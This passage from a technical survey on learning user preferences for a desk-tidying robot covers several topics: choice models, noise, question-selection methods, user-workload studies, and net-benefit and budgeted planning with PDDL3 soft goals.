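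Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often the user makes mistakes indicates the size of the utility gaps between end states. If a user picks 110 over 100 88% of the time and 100 over 000 98% of the time, the gaps are about 2 and 4, so the robot should stop rather than take the even chance. This assumes that people are less consistent exactly where they have less at stake. Asking about the gamble directly ("would you rather I stopped, or took an even chance?") avoids this assumption.

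The model measures these gaps in units of the user's noise. One unit is the gap at which the user picks the better desk 73% of the time. An attentive user who picks the desk with the mug on its coaster 98% of the time gets a gap of 4, and a distracted user who picks it 73% of the time gets a gap of 1, though both may care equally about the mug. This difference in scale doesn't affect which desk or gamble comes out best, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. It does matter if the planner subtracts a penalty for its actions, since the same penalty would count for four times as much with the distracted user.

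Comparisons also don't determine the zero point. If we add 100 to every desk's utility, the differences stay the same. This is harmless for end states, because every run has exactly one and so gains the same 100. But adding a constant to the reward at each step can change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues give the example of a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If we add 2 to every step, the robot gains 1 point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between clips of equal length fit both versions equally well.

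Comparisons don't fix the utility function's zero point, so a robot can learn from them that 110 is the best desk within reach and still not know whether the user would accept it. A few success labels can resolve this by locating the threshold for acceptance. Labels don't rank the desks that meet the threshold, so the robot still needs comparisons to choose among them.

A designer might hope to get a ranking out of labels by pairing each accepted desk with a rejected one and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show what this produces when the winner and loser of each pair come independently from their own groups. The score of a state $x$ is

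$$\log\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}$$

where $p_+(x)$ is how common the state is among the winners and $p_-(x)$ is how common it is among the losers. If the user labelled a single pool of desks, this works out as the log odds that they accept $x$, plus a constant. So 111 scores higher than 110 only if the user accepts it more reliably, not because they like it better. The result is worse if the winners are the user's own photographs of tidy desks and the losers are the robot's failures, because then a desk also gains points for being photographed often.

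The comparisons also have to link different kinds of end state. If every comparison is between two desks with stacked papers or two desks with scattered papers, the answers don't show how much the user cares whether the papers are stacked.

### Every answer as a choice from a set

The reward-rational choice model of Jeon and colleagues extends the same idea to other kinds of answer. For end states, it gives the probability that the user chooses option $c$ from a set $C$ as

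$$P(c\mid u)=\frac{e^{\beta u(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta u(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $\psi(c)$ is the end state that option $c$ stands for, and $\beta$ is how reliably the user picks the best option. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows, their choice comes closer to guaranteeing that no other option is better. With two desks and $\beta=1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

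To use this scheme, the designer has to decide which options the user was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues work this out for comparisons, corrections, and reward and punishment, among other kinds of feedback. Ratings and rankings also fit the scheme.

| Question about the finished desk | Options the answer implies |
|---|---|
| Is this acceptable? | The desk shown, or the desk the user expected |
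| How good is it, from 1 to 5? | The desk shown, or the user's standard for each grade in turn |
| Which of these two is better? | The two desks shown |
| Can you rank these? | All the desks, then all except the best, and so on |
| Can you put it right? | The desk before and after, or every desk the user could have made |

The first row changes what a success label means. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations. So a user who has come to expect tidy desks may reject one they would have accepted a month earlier. A learner with a fixed threshold would infer a change in the user's preferences.

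For rankings, the formula gives the Plackett-Luce model, in which the user picks the best desk, then the best of the rest, and so on until none are left. With our desk utility, the chance that a user ranks 111, 110 and 011 in the right order is $0.72\times0.95\approx0.69$. Some methods instead split a ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a separate answer. This is convenient, but the pairs aren't independent, so a learner that counts all 28 pairs from one ranking of eight desks will be overconfident.

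The conclusion drawn from a correction depends heavily on which set of options the user is assumed to have chosen from. When the user turns 100 into 110, the cautious reading is that they compared only the desk before with the desk after, so the mug's weight is positive. The broader reading is that they could have left the desk alone or made any one of three changes, and chose 110 over 000 and 101 as well. This implies that the mug matters more than the laptop, which is more informative but wrong if the user didn't notice that the laptop was open. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may choose the wrong set, because nobody observes an implicit set.

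A learner can combine different kinds of answer by multiplying their probabilities if the answers are independent given the utility function. Each kind can have its own $\beta$.

### How much noise to assume

If all the answers are equally noisy and the utilities can take any size, $\beta$ makes no difference, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling every utility. $\beta$ does matter when the candidate utilities have fixed sizes, as in the two-desk update. A single answer "A" there raises the probability of hypothesis 1 from 0.5 to 0.66 with $\beta=0.5$, to 0.77 with $\beta=1$ and to 0.89 with $\beta=2$, so a learner with a higher $\beta$ is misled more if the answer was a slip.

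Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, where overestimating $\beta$ did much more damage than underestimating it. They explain that if the user makes no mistakes, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. But if the user makes a mistake, the probability of the mistaken answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as $\beta$ rises. They therefore advise designers who lack a good estimate to guess low.

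Estimating $\beta$ well may not take many questions. Ghosal and colleagues gave people four known reward functions to apply, collected five answers for each, and measured how well the answers matched. For the desk, this would mean asking the user to judge pairs by a stated points system before asking what they really want. When the simulated feedback was very noisy, the learner that estimated $\beta$ this way did much better than one that assumed $\beta=1$. Estimating it also helped when the simulated people were systematically biased, not just noisy. One weakness is that people may apply a points system more or less carefully than they judge their own desk.

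Noisy answers hurt performance even when the learner models the noise. In a benchmark that Abdelkareem and colleagues report, two leading methods did well only when the simulated expert made no errors. Both got significantly worse as the answers became more random.

### Answers that don't fit

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for ties. A designer can count the answer "they're the same" as half a vote for each desk, or use one of the extensions that Fang and colleagues list, which give ties their own probability.

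"I can't tell" is a different answer from "they're equally good". Knox and colleagues offered people both answers, and left the "can't tell" responses out of their data. A user who can't decide between desks 110 and 011 may not value them equally. One test is to improve one of the desks slightly, for example by squaring up the stack of papers. If the user valued the two equally, they should now prefer the improved desk, but if they found the two hard to compare, they will probably still be unable to choose. A single utility function can't represent this difficulty, because it gives each desk a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. A learner could instead keep several utility functions and treat one desk as better only when all of them rank it higher.

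Some preferences are cyclic, so no utility function fits them. Suppose a user prefers the desk with neater papers but, when the papers look about equally neat, prefers the desk with the nearer mug. From desk A to B to C, the papers get slightly messier and the mug gets nearer. The user picks B over A and C over B because the mug is nearer, but picks A over C because the difference in neatness is now obvious. If the user makes each of these choices 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the three desks equal utilities and predicts that the user will pick either desk in a pair with 50% probability.

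The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when the user's order of preference is clear. If a user picks the worse desk 10% of the time, however much better the other one is, then the better desk wins 90% of the time in each of the three pairs that three ranked desks form. When each pair is asked about equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 84% for neighbouring desks in the ranking and 96% for the best against the worst. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting finds the closest model of the Bradley-Terry form, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. So when the user's choices don't follow that form, the utilities the robot learns depend on which questions it asked.

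Checking whether a user's answers are consistent enough for a utility function takes a lot of data. The answers must at least satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that a user who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. The usual tests assume that this holds and look for violations, so finding none may only mean that there were too few answers. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) proposes a test that assumes a violation and can produce positive evidence for transitivity. The paper's simulations use between 100 and 900 answers per pair. For eight desks, even 100 per pair comes to 2,800 answers, so a robot with one user will in practice have to assume transitivity.

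A user's answer can also depend on which other desks are shown. The choice formula implies that adding a third desk never changes the relative odds of the first two. Suppose a user is evenly split between 110 and 011, and the robot adds a second version of 110 with the mug handle turned the other way. The formula predicts that each desk gets a third of the choices. A real user would more likely keep choosing 011 half the time and split the other half between the two near-copies. A learner would then give 011 a utility $\ln 2\approx0.69$ higher than each copy, although the user likes them equally. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem. Showing only two desks at a time avoids it.

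### How well the models fit people

Knox and colleagues tested two models on 1,812 answers from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van driving around a grid. The researchers had taught participants what each event was worth in dollars, so the true reward function was known. The standard model, in which people compare the total reward within each clip, had an average loss of 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). That corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 54%. A model based on regret, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving, had a loss of 0.57, or about 57%. Both losses are high partly because some pairs were close and no model can score below 0.69 on an answer of "same".

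The regret model did better partly because people considered where a clip left the van as well as what it had earned so far. This matters less for end-state judgements. Knox and colleagues note that the two models coincide when both runs start in the same state, have predictable results and finish in states where nothing more can happen. Users may still respond to what they think a finished desk will lead to, however. The clips were mostly fragments of a task, so the data don't show how well the Bradley-Terry model fits judgements of end states.

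How well a preference model fits people's answers also depends on how the designer asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers follow a chosen model without changing what they wanted. Showing people the quantities the model uses worked well, and so did training them to apply the model. Changing only the wording of the question worked for some models and settings. When trained people moved to a new task, their answers no longer matched any one model, possibly because they were tired.

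Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that answers reflect the interface as well as the person. They also cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm. Similarly, a user who wants the robot to try harder might reject a desk they would have been happy to work at.

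## Which questions to ask and what they cost the user

The user's total effort is roughly the number of questions the robot asks times the effort of answering each one, and lowering one often raises the other. Asking the user to rank all eight desks takes only one question, but answering it is laborious. Yes-or-no questions about single desks are easy to answer but reveal little, so the robot has to ask more of them.

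### Counting questions

Suppose ten yes/no features describe the desk and the user wants exactly one of the 1,024 possible states, each equally likely. The robot can find that state with ten noiseless yes/no answers if each answer halves the remaining candidates, as the answer to "Should the papers be stacked?" does. If the robot instead shows one state at a time and asks whether it's the right one, it needs about 512 questions on average, because nearly every answer is a "no" that rules out a single state. One bit is the information provided by the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The robot needs ten bits to identify the state, and the first answer about a single state provides 0.011 bits on average.

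This would be a serious problem for end-state judgements if users cared only about one perfect state, but most users also prefer some imperfect desks to others, so the robot can learn from comparisons. It can show two desks that differ only in whether the papers are stacked, and the user's choice shows whether they want them stacked. Ten such comparisons identify the best desk, provided that the preferred value of each feature doesn't depend on the others. They don't show how the user would trade one feature against another, so a robot that can't reach the best desk has to ask more questions.

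Mistakes increase the number of questions needed. If the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, each answer provides at most 0.53 bits of information, so finding one state among 1,024 takes at least 19 answers on average.

### Uncertainty and information gain

The simplest rule for choosing a question is to ask where the learner is most uncertain. A single neural network gives a score but no measure of its reliability, so designers often train several networks (an ensemble) and ask about the cases on which they disagree. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early study in which people compared short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers trained three networks, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks,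 this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

A robot may be unable to predict a user's answer because it hasn't learned what the user wants or because the user has no clear preference. Asking helps only in the first case. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right, asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

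Their rule is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

$$I=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_u\big[H(\text{answer}\mid u)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's utility function $u$, averaged over the candidates for $u$.

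Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two sets of user weights on papers, mug and laptop, (4, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 4). Under the Bradley-Terry model of how people answer, four possible questions compare as follows.

| Desks shown | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, and 110 with the mug handle turned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
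| 111 and 000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 010 and 001 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 100 and 001 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

A robot that considered only its own uncertainty would rate the near-identical desks as highly as 100 and 001. Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal, a popular method of choosing questions to eliminate as many reward functions as possible, has a similar flaw, because showing the user two identical options counts as an optimal question. They explain that the method works in practice only because the optimiser usually gets stuck on some other question first.

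Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people, with 15 participants judging simulated tasks and 12 judging a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The questions compared trajectories, but the information-gain rule requires only a model of how users answer, so it applies unchanged to end states.

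The robot also uses this rule to decide when to stop. Each question $q$ has a cost $c(q)$, such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot asks the question with the highest $I-c(q)$ until that difference is negative for every question. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the optimal time to stop. Answers overlap, so a series of questions never provides more information than the sum of what each question would provide alone. If no single question is worth its cost, no series is either. The designer still has to decide how many seconds of the user's time one bit of information is worth.

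### Regret and the value of an answer

Bits measure how much the robot learns about the user, not how much better the desk will be. If the robot has time to do all three jobs, it should produce 111 for either candidate user in the table, so asking the user to choose between 100 and 001 wastes their time, even though the question yields 0.72 bits.

Minimax regret focuses on the decision. Let $U$ be the set of utility functions that fit the user's answers so far. *RIGA* (2023), which combines this approach with a genetic algorithm, sets out the definitions in three steps:

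1. The pairwise max regret of choosing state $x$ over state $x'$ is the most the user could lose by it: $\max_{u\in U}[u(x')-u(x)]$.
2. The max regret of $x$ is the largest of these losses over all the alternatives $x'$.
3. The minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any state has, and the robot recommends that state.

The robot keeps asking until the minimax regret falls below a tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, it ends up with a state that is certainly the best available.

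For example, suppose the robot has time for two of its three jobs, so it can reach 110, 101 or 011. The possible weights are 2 to 5 for the papers, 1 to 3 for the mug, and 0 to 3 for the laptop. Choosing 110 could leave the user 2 points worse off than 101, if the laptop is worth 3 and the mug 1, and at most 1 point worse off than 011, so its max regret is 2. The max regret is 3 for 101 and 5 for 011, so the robot recommends 110.

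A common next step is to ask the user to compare the recommended state with the one that could beat it by the most, here 110 with 101. Whichever the user picks, the minimax regret drops to 1. A robot with a tolerance of 1 point can stop after this answer, although it doesn't show whether the papers are worth 2 points or 5. Stopping early saves only one question here, since two comparisons would find the best of three states. It can save many more with thousands of states, because one constraint on the weights can rule out many states at once.

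To answer these questions, the user has to compare complete outcomes, which can be tiring when an outcome has many features. Braziunas and Boutilier, who model utility as a sum of points for groups of features, therefore rely mostly on local queries, which each concern only a few features. For example, a robot could ask about the papers and the mug without mentioning the laptop. Braziunas and Boutilier still need some global queries about complete outcomes, because local queries can't put the points of different groups on a common scale.

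Minimax regret handles mistakes badly. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes it as working under strict uncertainty, in which each answer adds a constraint and no utility function is more probable than another. If the user gives one wrong answer, the robot can permanently rule out their true utility function. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) replaces the worst-case loss with an expected loss under a probability distribution over the weights, so later answers can outweigh a mistake.

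The most direct rule is to ask the question with the highest value of information, net of its cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_a\Big[\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid a]\Big]-\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)]-c(q)$$

Here $a$ is the user's answer. The first term is the value the robot expects from its choice after hearing the answer, and the second is the value it expects without asking. With the two earlier candidate users, whose weights are 4, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 4, a robot that has time for only one job can expect at most 2.5 points without asking. If it first asks the user to compare 100 with 001, it can expect 3.86, so the question is worth asking if it costs the user less than the equivalent of 1.36 points.

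With this rule, stopping when no single question is worth its cost can be a mistake, because two answers that are each too weak to change the robot's choice may change it together.

### ReQueST

The value of information is often impossible to compute. A robot that sees the world through a camera would have to work out, for every possible answer, how well it would perform after learning from it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, replace it with four simpler measures. Their method, ReQueST, also asks about behaviour that has never happened. It works as follows:

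1. The robot acts at random, without the user, and trains a generative model on the results. This model predicts which starting states are likely and what each action leads to.
2. An optimiser searches for a hypothetical trajectory $\tau$ that maximises $J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$. The acquisition function $J$ measures how useful the user's labels would be, $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts.
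3. The user labels each transition (a state, an action and the next state) as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. An ensemble of classifiers learns from the labels. The reward for a transition is a fixed number for each class, weighted by the estimated probability of that class.
5. The process repeats until the user is satisfied with what the robot has learned, and a planner then uses the learned reward.

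ReQueST makes one trajectory for each of four acquisition functions:

- **Uncertainty.** The classifiers disagree about the trajectory as much as possible.
- **High predicted reward.** The user sees what the model currently rates as best and can correct it. If a tidying robot has learned only that clear surfaces are good, it might show a desk with everything swept onto the floor. VICE-RAQ, a method for learning from success labels, also asks about the states it rates most likely to be successes.
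- **Low predicted reward.** The user sees what the model rates as worst, which adds examples of unsafe states that would otherwise be rare.
- **Novelty.** The trajectory is as far as possible from those the user has already labelled.

In the main safety test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal region without entering a trap. It started in a corner far from the trap during training, but in the test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. With the baseline methods, the user could judge only trajectories the agent had produced in training. These methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

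The queries also corrected overrated behaviour, as intended. At first, the labelled states were neutral near the start and good further up and to the right, so the model rated states even further in that direction higher still. This led to a query about the far corner. The user labelled it neutral, which removed the agent's incentive to overshoot the goal.

Several details limit what this test shows. The researchers deliberately put the trap far from where the agents started in training, so the baselines rarely reached it. When Reddy and colleagues tested agents in their training setting, ReQueST did no better than the baselines in navigation or in classifying handwritten digits, and sometimes did worse. It did beat them in a car-racing game, also without a change of setting, where ordinary driving produced few examples of unsafe states. Asking about randomly chosen positions also worked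 in the navigation task, though it took more questions. So part of the advantage came from being able to ask about any position, not from the four acquisition functions.

All the users were simulated and always applied the true reward function. They could interpret any trajectory, including ones that would confuse a person. In the car-racing game, the least realistic trajectories were incomprehensible, and the method worked best when it stayed close to realistic driving.

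In ReQueST the user labels transitions, so in principle they could object to an action as well as its result. But the simulated users in the navigation and driving tests looked only at the next state. In the navigation test each hypothetical trajectory was also a single step long, so the user was in effect judging one position at a time. This is close to an end-state judgement, except that the run could have continued from there.

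### ReQueST with human users

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later tested ReQueST with people. The agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching some blocks. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arenas so that the agent could learn a dynamics model. Contractors then gave ten hours of feedback on hypothetical clips by drawing a curve that rated every moment from −1 to 1.

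In the version with the edge, the ReQueST agent had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than a standard reinforcement learner, which fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. All of the ReQueST agent's unsafe events in training were mistakes contractors made while exploring. However, it collected only two of the three apples on average, while the standard learner collected all three.

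Counting only the answers can be misleading. Feedback took 10 of the 170 hours, and the rest went into work needed before the questions could be asked. A robot can reuse its dynamics model for other tasks in the same setting, so the average time per task falls as tasks are added. The agent also stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 rating curves, so the contractors could have done less.

Simpler answers were easier to give but didn't teach the agent the task. When Rahtz and colleagues used the labels good, unsafe and neutral instead of curves, the agent struggled to collect even one apple consistently. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed it eating an apple, so the labels contained almost no examples of success. With curves, users could give partial credit for getting closer to an apple, which almost every clip could show. A designer who uses success labels for end states will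 have the same problem if the robot rarely succeeds at first.

### Time per answer

Rahtz and colleagues report that each curve took about 90 seconds for a clip of less than a second, although 700 curves in ten hours works out at about 51 seconds each. Comparisons are much faster. In the 2017 study, Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second clips, and answers took three to five seconds on average. Learning a simulated robot task took 700 answers, and learning an Atari game took 5,500.

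Christiano and colleagues also tried single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks. With 700 comparisons, the agents learned much less from frames, and the researchers estimate that matching the clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. The tasks were mostly about movement, such as running or hopping, and had no finished result to judge, so this doesn't show that end-state judgements are uninformative. A frame from the middle of a run shows little about how well a robot runs, but a picture of a finished desk shows most of what matters about the tidying. A program supplied the labels, so the experiment measured what frames reveal, not how long people take to judge them.

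On time, they say only that comparing clips is nearly as fast as comparing individual states. Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. A longer clip was more informative than a short one, but less informative per frame. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* that judgements about a single frame can be easy to collect, but they didn't measure this either.

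### Workload

The time a user takes to answer a question doesn't measure how tiring it is, so researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate how demanding a task was.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a new way of making questions. It draws several possible sets of reward weights from the robot's current beliefs, works out the best trajectory for each, and shows the user the pair with the highest information gain. It also changes the imagined surroundings, for example by turning grass into gravel, to find a setting where the user's choice between the two trajectories would reveal more about what they want. A tidying robot could apply this to end states by showing the user the best desk arrangement under each of two candidate utility functions.

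Each of the 25 participants used CRED and two other methods, answering six questions per task. Their median workload was 1.83 with CRED, against 2.67 and 2.33 with the others, and their median ease rating was 6 out of 7, against 4.5 and 5. CRED also learned more accurately. In a delivery task, its learned rewards had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true ones, against 0.57 and 0.38. Participants compared routes drawn as arrows on a map or table, and the researchers told them which preferences to apply. Someone working out their own preferences might find the same questions harder.

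Better questions don't always feel easier to answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot that had already seen demonstrations in which the person neglected some feature, such as how close a coffee mug came to a laptop. They tested two improvements. One discarded what the robot had wrongly inferred about the neglected feature, which steered its questions towards that feature. The other told the user which feature the robot was unsure about and asked them to focus on it.

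In a study with 12 participants and ten questions per task, changing the questions and adding the explanation each made the learned reward more accurate, and the two worked better together. Only the explanation reduced the NASA-TLX workload, as changing the questions alone had no measurable effect on it ($p=0.985$). The explanation also made the questions easier to answer, perhaps because users no longer had to consider everything at once.

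The benefit of explanations may not last, because in simulations with one neglected feature they helped at first, but performance fell as the questions continued. A user who attends only to the laptop doesn't show how much it matters compared with keeping the mug upright. Some participants noticed this too, including one who was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature and another who preferred to do the balancing themselves. For the desk, a robot might therefore explain its first few questions and then go back to asking for overall judgements.

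Merker and colleagues also used trajectory comparisons. Their participants reported much less physical demand than people in an earlier study who guided a robot's arm by hand, though the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

### Asking in words or showing results

A robot could also ask the user what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) weigh the user's time and effort against how well the system predicts their decisions. They had GPT-4 interview people in one of three ways: making up examples for them to label, asking yes/no questions, or asking open-ended questions. The topics were which articles a person would like to read, when it's acceptable to steal bread, and which email addresses a program should accept.

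Across all the methods, 388 participants spent five minutes each, and the model then predicted their decisions about new cases. The interviews often led to better predictions than prompts people wrote themselves or labels they gave to existing examples. Participants also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Because everyone had the same amount of time, the comparison measures how much a minute of the user's attention improves predictions, which is more useful to know than how much a question improves them. The model is now very old, so we can infer little about current systems from the size of the advantage.

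Describing preferences in words works less well when people don't know their own trade-offs. A traveller may ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but happily accept 3.3 if the meals are much cheaper, and may not realise this until they see such a restaurant. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents discover these trade-offs better by showing users plans or by asking about their preferences.

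The researchers built 88 travel requests, each of which ruled out plans that a simulated user would accept. Before revising a request, the agent could ask the user for up to ten responses, each either an answer to a question or a judgement of a plan. A separate planner then used the revised request to choose a trip. The researchers scored each revision from 0 to 100 using weighted F1, which is low if the revision excludes acceptable plans or allows unacceptable ones.

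| How the agent revised the request | Score | Trips the user accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Showed one plan outside the request at a time | 15.0 | 35% |
| Showed pairs of plans to test a guessed trade-off | 12.3 | 26% |
| Asked about preferences | 5.3 | 22% |
| Checked plans itself, without the user | 3.5 | 19% |
| No revision | 0.7 | 12% |

These results are for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ways of showing plans also beat asking. Most of the improvement came from the first few units, so a robot that can take up little of the user's time should show a plan early. But when agents were free to choose, only about a tenth of their actions were showing plans, while three quarters were asking questions or checking plans themselves.

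Some of the advantage may come from how the simulated user answered. It never mentioned numbers or thresholds, so an agent that asked how low a rating could go didn't get a figure. An agent that showed a plan knew the plan's exact prices and ratings and could work out the threshold from the verdict. Real travellers are often vague too, but many could say "about 3.5". Zhang and colleagues compared the simulated user's choices between plans with those of 20 people. Its choices matched the majority in 11 of 12 scenarios, with a tie in the last. That test didn't cover its answers to questions.

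The study also favours showing plans because it counts judging a plan and answering a question as one unit each. Reading the flights, hotels and restaurants for a trip of several days probably takes longer than answering one question about restaurants. If it takes three times as long, a user could answer thirty questions in the time it takes to judge ten plans, and the study doesn't show which would work better.

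The two studies suggest that, for the desk, it makes sense to ask an open question first, to find features missing from the robot's description, and then to ask about finished desks, to learn how the user weighs the features against each other.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies timed people judging end states. The table shows what their users judged and how the researchers measured the cost.

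| Study | What the user judged | Users | Measure of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Pairs of short clips | Contractors | Seconds per answer |
| Reddy and colleagues | Transitions | Simulated | Number of labels |
| Rahtz and colleagues | Every moment of a clip | Contractors | Hours, seconds per clip |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Pairs of trajectories | 15 and 12 people | Ease rating |
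| Tung and colleagues | Pairs of trajectories | 25 people | NASA-TLX, ease rating |
| Merker and colleagues | Pairs of trajectories | 12 people | NASA-TLX, ease rating |
| Li and colleagues | Written examples and questions | 388 people | Reported effort in a fixed five minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Travel plans | Simulated | Units of feedback |

The travel plans are the closest to end states, because the user judges what they would get and not how the agent found it. But a trip unfolds over several days, so a plan is partly a trajectory. Zhang and colleagues also built a shopping version, where the result is a set of products, which is a clearer end state, but they didn't compare showing with asking in that version.

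Judging a still picture instead of a clip of a second or two can save at most a few seconds, but the saving should be much larger for long tasks. If a robot takes five minutes to tidy a desk, watching two films of it at normal speed takes ten minutes, while comparing two photographs of the finished desks takes the same time however long the robot worked. The user still has to understand what they are looking at. This takes seconds for a desk, but for a reorganised filing system it could take longer than watching the work.

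## Planning towards the states a user prefers

Once a robot has learned a utility function, it can use a planner, a program that searches for a good sequence of actions. The planner uses the dynamics model to predict where each sequence would leave the desk, and the utility function to rate that end state. This rating isn't enough, because a planner that considered nothing else would spend an hour on even a tiny improvement.

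### Net benefit

Net benefit planning subtracts the cost of the actions from the utility of the result. Lindsay and colleagues define the net benefit of a plan $\pi$ that ends in state $s_n$ as

$$NB(\pi,s_n)=u(s_n)-\sum_{a\in\pi}C(a)$$

where $C(a)$ is the cost of action $a$, for example in time, energy or wear. The planner looks for the plan with the highest net benefit.

Suppose the robot can leave the desk in one of three states. Desk A is perfectly tidy, desk B is nearly as good and much quicker to reach, and desk C is its current state. The robot loses one point for each minute of work.

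| Desk | Utility | Cost | Net benefit | With utilities tripled | With utilities divided by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 3 | 23 | −4.5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0.75 |

With the original utilities, the robot should produce B, which has a net benefit of 6. If we multiply every utility by $k$, A beats B when $10k-7>8k-2$, which means $k>2.5$. If $k$ is below 0.4, the robot should leave the desk alone.

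A user who makes no mistakes prefers A to B and B to C whatever $k$ is, so their judgements of end states don't show how much effort a better desk is worth. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model doesn't show this either, because the fitted utilities are in units of the user's noise. The robot may therefore do more work for a careful user than for a distracted one who wants the same things.

To learn the exchange rate between utility and effort, the robot has to mention effort in its questions. It could ask "Would you rather have B in two minutes or A in seven?" A user who picks A has a $k$ above 2.5. If the user picks B, the robot can ask whether B is worth two minutes. If the user says yes, $k$ lies between 0.4 and 2.5. Asking about more pairs narrows the range. The answers are still judgements of end states if we treat the finishing time as one more feature of the state.

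Some users can state the rate directly. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2006) give the example of a user who wants every airplane in a fleet to fly, even if another plan would save 100 units of fuel. They set the penalty for an unused airplane at 100 times the penalty for a unit of fuel. At exactly that rate the two plans are equal, so the user's statement only sets a lower limit on the rate.

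A budget removes the need for an exchange rate. *In Search of Tractability for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Katz and Mirkis) explains that net benefit planning assumes that value and cost are comparable. Oversubscription planning doesn't need this assumption, because it looks for the most valuable end state that the robot can reach within a fixed cost. With a budget of five minutes, the robot produces B even if we triple the utilities. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) sets budgets at 25%, 50% and 75% of the cost of an initial plan for all the goals. A user may find it easier to choose a percentage like this than a number of points per minute.

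Budgets make the planning harder, though. Suppose the papers are worth 4 points and take three minutes, the mug is worth 2 and takes one, and the laptop is worth 1 and takes two. A net benefit planner that deducts a point for each minute can consider each job separately, and does the papers and the mug. With a budget of three minutes, it has to consider combinations. If it starts with the job that earns the most per minute, it does the mug and then the laptop, for 3 points, although the papers alone would earn 4. Choosing the best combination is the knapsack problem, which Katz and Mirkis use to prove that oversubscription planning is NP-complete even when no job affects another.

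### Soft goals

A soft goal is a condition that the user would like to hold at the end but can do without. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard way to describe problems to a planner, and Gerevini and Long's version, PDDL3, added soft goals. A designer names each preference and gives it a penalty. For the desk, this could be:

```
(preference papers (stacked papers))
(preference mug (on mug coaster))
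(preference laptop (closed laptop))

(:metric minimize (+ (* 4 (is-violated papers))
                     (* 2 (is-violated mug))
                     (is-violated laptop)
                     (minutes-used)))
```

With the times above, dealing with the papers and the mug scores $1+4=5$, doing all three jobs scores 6 and doing nothing scores 7, so the planner again leaves the laptop open. Minimising penalties plus time ranks the plans the same way as maximising net benefit, because each score is 7 minus the net benefit.

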